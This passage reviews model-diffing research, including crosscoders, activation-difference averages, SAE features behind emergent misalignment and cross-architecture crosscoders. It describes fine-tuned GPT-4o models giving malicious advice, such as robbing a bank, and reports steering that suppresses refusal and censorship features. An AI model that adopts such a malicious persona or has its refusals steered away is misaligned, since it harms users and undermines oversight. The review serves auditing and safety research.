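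Steering with the misalignment feature also made the base model misbehave, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened or triggered something the base model already had. The lengths of the feature directions also support this. In one run, the two directions of the most extreme feature split their combined length roughly 52.5 to 47.5, which gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.55, well inside the shared range under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs. Delta-Crosscoder finds this feature only because Kassem and colleagues rank features instead of applying a fixed cut-off. But the two directions of a typical feature in that run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, so similar lengths don't show that a feature is the same in both models.

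A method designed to find small differences might also find them where none exist. Kassem and colleagues tested for this by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy. The most extreme split was 50.8 to 49.2, and no features passed the two checks. This is reassuring, but an identical copy is an easy control. Comparing two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds would show whether the method mistakes ordinary drift for a meaningful change.

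### Reading the average difference

There is a much simpler way to find out what narrow fine-tuning did. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtract the base activations at the middle layer from the fine-tuned ones, and average over the texts at each of the first five token positions:

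$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\big).$$

They interpret the resulting vectors by inserting each one into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and recording which words it predicts. For the model that likes cats, the top predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also use the vectors for steering. When they steered a model trained on false baking advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about methods for baking cakes.

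They call the method the Activation Difference Lens and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, of the same four kinds that Kassem and colleagues later used. They gave the results to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. With at most five further prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent without the activation differences identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. For more detailed answers, the success rates were 30 per cent with the activation differences and 1 per cent without them.

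The vector $\bar\delta$ is a constant shift, which CKA ignores. If fine-tuning only added the same vector to every activation, a CKA heat map would show no change. Yet in these models, the shift alone was enough to reveal the subject of the training.

Kassem and colleagues compared their crosscoder with the activation difference on the same five-point grading scale. The crosscoder's dictionary was trained on 200 million tokens, but it did no better overall than the activation difference, which is computed by subtracting two averages. The two methods did about equally well on emergent misalignment and false facts, both got full marks on the guessing game, and the activation difference did better on the cat model. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the activation difference, which came from an agent that could question the models.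 Their own grader, another language model, was given only example texts and steered replies. On the other hand, they normally included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text when they had it, and an auditor might not have it. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference in the two settings they tried.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides evidence for the objection that these models make the test too easy. All the training documents for one of these models concern the same subject, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along the shift $\bar\delta$ with the base model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tried. The loss on ordinary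 text fell in two of them, so the shift had been making their predictions on that text worse, as one would expect from overfitting. The result for the third model, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing the component along almost any direction disrupted it.

The researchers then mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text as training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the broad subject. In some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, the mixing also made fine-tuning less effective at instilling the false facts, which may partly explain the weaker traces. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, also left little or no trace.

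Averaging over random text is a poor way to detect a rarely active feature. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 10 in one text out of a thousand, the vector contributes only 0.01 to the average. A feature that responds to requests for harmful instructions could easily be this rare on the web. Crosscoders don't average over texts this way, and they have revealed many such features in Gemma's chat version. The average activation difference is therefore a sensible first check, but a crosscoder is more useful for broad training, where that check is likely to show nothing.

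The objection also applies to Delta-Crosscoder, since its ten models come from the same kinds of training. Rerunning it on models trained with unrelated text mixed in would show whether the difference loss can find a change that isn't always present.

### Finding features behind emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety application with the most direct evidence, which uses neither a crosscoder nor an average of raw activations. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and these models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the one trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

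The researchers had an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer with text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They used it unchanged on the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and computed how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each.
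3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of the replies incoherent.
4. They subtracted the same ten directions in the misaligned models.

The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers call the toxic persona, was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is more convincing because the researchers had picked the ten features out of a thousand for causing misalignment in the original model, which partly guaranteed the first result. They had not selected the features for suppressing misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

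Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character during pre-training, and that training on bad advice strengthens its representations of malicious characters because they would give such advice. If this is right, a list of features that exist only in the fine-tuned model would leave out the toxic persona feature, which existed before fine-tuning and changed only in how active it is. An SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning and applied to it afterwards can detect this kind of change.

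The toxic persona feature also separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the models still showed no misalignment on the 44 questions. So a feature found by comparing two models could give developers early warning of misalignment when they train a third.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that produced it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for the old SAE to keep working. When they ranked features by their activity on the fine-tuning data instead of on the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could therefore shortlist features without knowing the misbehaviour in advance. But choosing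 among them by steering requires a way to measure the misbehaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have.

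## Comparing separately trained models for features only one of them has

A crosscoder can also compare models that were trained separately, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone who wants to apply a finding about one developer's model to another's needs this kind of comparison, but it is much harder than comparing a base model with its chat version. The two models may split text into different tokens and have different widths and numbers of layers. A feature that only one model has is a clue to what the training did when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, but unrelated models may have thousands of such features, most of them uninteresting.

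The models also have no common coordinates, so they can represent the same concept along unrelated directions, as in the rotated copy. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was an ordinary dense model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Many features that a standard crosscoder classed as shared had almost perpendicular directions in the two models. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share, but one would expect perpendicular directions whether or not the models shared the features.

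Chaudhari and colleagues addressed this by forcing some shared features to have the same direction in both models. This makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but is arbitrary for separately trained models. The final crosscoder had 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared, with no clear gap between the groups. The cut-offs were loose enough that a "dense-only" feature's direction could be 60 per cent as long in the mixture of experts as in the dense model. The researchers didn't examine what the features respond to, so these counts are weak evidence that the dense model has more concepts of its own.

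### Pairing activations and reserving features

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared larger models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1. For each comparison they collected 100 million pairs of activations from around the middle of the two models, on equal amounts of web text and chat. They paired the activations as follows:

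1. Skip whitespace and special tokens in both models.
2. Compare the text of the next token in each. If it is the same, pair the two activations.
3. Otherwise, add tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", the second side grows to two tokens.
4. Pair the activations at the last token of each side. The activation at "9" can draw on "198", so it should contain information about the whole number.

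This worked on just over 99 per cent of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models. Most of the failures were chats with emojis, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters.

Matching the text doesn't guarantee that both models have done the same processing by that point. If one model computes something a token or a few layers later than the other, as Mamba does with surnames, a concept they share could look exclusive to one of them. Skipping special tokens also leaves out the markers between chat turns, where many of Gemma's chat-only features were active.

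To counter the standard crosscoder's bias toward shared features, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, or DFC, which divides the features before training into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$:

$$\hat h^A=\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S} f_j\,d_j^A,\qquad \hat h^B=\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S} f_j\,d_j^B .$$

Features in $I_A$ read only A's activations and help reconstruct only those activations, so B's reconstruction error doesn't affect them. In the main experiments, each model had about 6,550 exclusive features, or 5 per cent of the 131,072 total.

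This design guarantees that the DFC doesn't use a feature in $I_A$ for B, but B may still have the concept. A concept that both models have can take up one feature in each exclusive set, which is the decoupling error again. The researchers also choose the size of the exclusive sets, so if Llama has only 1,000 concepts that Qwen lacks, the remaining 5,550 features in Llama's set will represent concepts that both models have, or nothing useful.

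### Tests against a standard crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B. They passed B's concepts through a random affine map to imitate a different architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the realistic case. It also usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, because an auditor can investigate a false positive but not a feature the DFC missed.

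They also beat a crosscoder that gives its designated shared features the same direction in both models. This baseline was easy to beat because the random map had moved nearly every shared concept to a different direction.

Real models have no list of true concepts to check features against, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They fitted an affine map between the models, as Chen and colleagues had done, and used it to map a feature's direction from the first model to the second. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the mapped one, using three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Exclusive features from the DFC mostly scored 5. The 500 features with the most unequal directions in the standard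 crosscoder more often scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both crosscoders.

This is fair evidence that the DFC is better at isolating features that don't transfer through the map, but much weaker evidence that the other model lacks those features. Chen and colleagues' Czech vector, which failed when transferred to the 9B Gemma model, would probably score 5 even though that model has a working Czech vector of its own.

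The maps may have a more basic problem. The published formula adds the map's offset to the transferred direction, although the offset should cancel for a steering vector. If the code does this too, the offset pushes the second model the same way whatever the feature. In three of the five published examples, strong steering made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", although the features concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language.

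The researchers also used the DFC itself to carry steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. Given a Llama vector $v^A$, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine similarity $w_i$ with it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

They rescaled the result to the length of $v^A$. Vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination had similar effects in both models, although no single feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any of them. This suggests the shared features do correspond, but the evidence consists of sample replies, with no random vectors for comparison.

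### Political and copyright features

The table shows what happened when Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified or suppressed the clearest exclusive features.

| Feature | Model | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3-8B | Produces pro-government propaganda | Discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which it normally refuses to do |
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Produces pro-government propaganda | Answers with less censorship |
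| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Treats a sandwich recipe as copyrighted | Attempts song lyrics, but mostly invents them |

For each feature, Claude graded replies to 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths. Stronger steering of the two political features in Qwen and Llama changed the replies more but left them coherent, while steering the other model had almost no effect. When the researchers asked about other countries, the steered models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or the United States, so the features aren't about propaganda or national pride in general. The copyright result is less clear because suppressing the feature made the replies much less coherent. A fourth feature made GPT-OSS-20B mention ChatGPT, but reliably only at strengths where its replies had begun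 to break down.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier research. The copyright feature surprised them, so it is the better example of what this method could add to an ordinary evaluation. The DeepSeek result does not independently replicate the Qwen one, since both models descend from Qwen.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes five DFCs trained on Llama and Qwen, three with different random seeds and two with smaller exclusive sets. It counts the party-alignment feature as rediscovered in all five and American exceptionalism in four. These counts depend on how loosely one matches descriptions. For example, one run's version of the party feature covers "authoritarian governments" in general. The standard crosscoder had a similar feature, but 1,897 others had more unequal directions, so an auditor who started with the most unequal might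 never have reached it.

### When "exclusive" is a mistake

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that most of the DFC's exclusive features don't correspond to any known difference in behaviour. A random sample of those with a perfect exclusivity score included features for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. It's hard to believe that either model learned nothing about these subjects.

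Some concepts appeared in both exclusive sets. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's exclusive features and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, and both groups included features for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training. The two models also refused requests of these kinds in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour differently, but acknowledge that many of these features are probably false positives.

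Another possible cause is that dictionaries can divide the same concepts differently. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a small SAE with separate features for colours and shapes, and a larger one with features such as "red circle" and "blue square". The larger SAE needs only one active feature per object instead of two. If a DFC gave one model a feature for red circles and gave the other model separate features for red and for circles, all three would count as exclusive even though both models represent red circles.

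Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore limit their claim to representations. They argue that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but that Llama may still have the concept. The feature's automatic description mentions Chinese human rights issues, dissent and persecution, which Llama presumably represents too. Qwen may have a connection between these topics and censorship that Llama lacks.

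### Concept matching in vision

A method from vision research avoids some of these mistakes by searching the second network's activations directly, without requiring its dictionary to contain a matching feature. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare image classifiers one class at a time:

1. They cut images that the networks assign to the class into patches and record each network's activations, $A_1$ and $A_2$.
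2. They factorise the first network's activations as $A_1\approx U_1W_1$. Each of the ten rows of $W_1$ is a concept, and $U_1$ gives its strength in every patch.
3. They fit a sparse linear regression that predicts $U_1$ from $A_2$. The correlation between the predicted and true strengths of a concept measures how well the second network represents it.
4. They repeat this in the other direction.

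A test of the method used two networks, one trained on bird photographs in which a pink square often marked one species, and the other on photographs in which the square did not indicate the species. The second network's activations predicted two of the first network's concepts well but not its pink-square concept, for which the correlation was near zero.

They then tested whether poorly matched concepts affect the first network's output. They replaced one concept's true strengths with the predicted ones, rebuilt the network's activations and ran its final classifier. The baseline used strengths predicted from the first network's own activations. For concepts that contributed a lot to the classification, worse predictions changed the output more. For unimportant concepts, even bad predictions made no difference. A list of unmatched concepts therefore needs to be sorted by importance before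 anyone acts on it.

Most concepts had a correlation above 0.6, and Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the difference between networks to concepts of medium similarity and medium importance. A few concepts were important but poorly matched. For barbells, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting the bar, but the best prediction of this concept from a small vision transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. The transformer might still represent hands at another layer or in a nonlinear form, which this regression would miss.

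One could run the same check on the DFC's features, for example by training a regression on Llama's activations to predict when Qwen's party-alignment feature is active. If the regression succeeded, Llama's activations would contain the information, and only the way Qwen uses it would be exclusive to Qwen.

### Finding what a larger model adds

One can look for concepts that a larger model has and a smaller one lacks by trying to predict the larger model's concepts from the smaller model's activations. Kondapaneni and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and with small and large vision transformers. In both comparisons, they found fairly important concepts in one network that the other represented poorly.

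The evidence for language models is less direct. GPT-OSS-20B has more parameters than the DeepSeek model but is narrower, with 2,880 dimensions instead of 4,096. They also differ in developer, data and training, so the copyright feature can't be attributed to size. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares SAE features from a 124-million-parameter diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, with features from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Because the widths differ, it projects the features onto the vocabulary before comparing them. This method could miss features that have little direct effect on any token, such as the confidence features that Chen and colleagues transferred between GPT-2 models.

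Two sizes of Pythia would make a cleaner test, since they share a tokenizer and training data. The DFC should probably reserve more features for the larger model. The test would also need a control that compares two Pythia models of the same size trained with different random seeds. If 500 exclusive features pass every check in the control, finding 500 when comparing a small model with a large one is no evidence that size added any features.

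### What a confirmed exclusive feature rules out

If further checks confirm that Qwen has a feature that Llama lacks, an SAE moved from Llama to Qwen would have no latent for it. Failing to find the feature in Llama would be no evidence that Qwen lacks it. If a probe for the feature were moved from Qwen to Llama, the feature would be missing there, but the probe might still score well by detecting a related topic, such as Chinese politics.

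A feature that only one model has can also limit how far a transferred result applies. A refusal direction transferred from Llama might make Qwen refuse harmless requests as effectively as Qwen's own direction does. But Qwen's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square also depends on the party-alignment feature. Testing whether the Llama direction controls this refusal too would require subtracting it and asking Qwen about Tiananmen Square. This limit applies only to findings that involve the party-alignment feature, so it is no reason to distrust a transferred probe for tense.

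A list of exclusive features can also be incomplete. In the three DFC runs that differed only in random seed, a feature for the persecuted Falun Gong movement and one for disputes in the South China Sea each appeared in only one run. An auditor who relied on any single run would have missed at least one of them.
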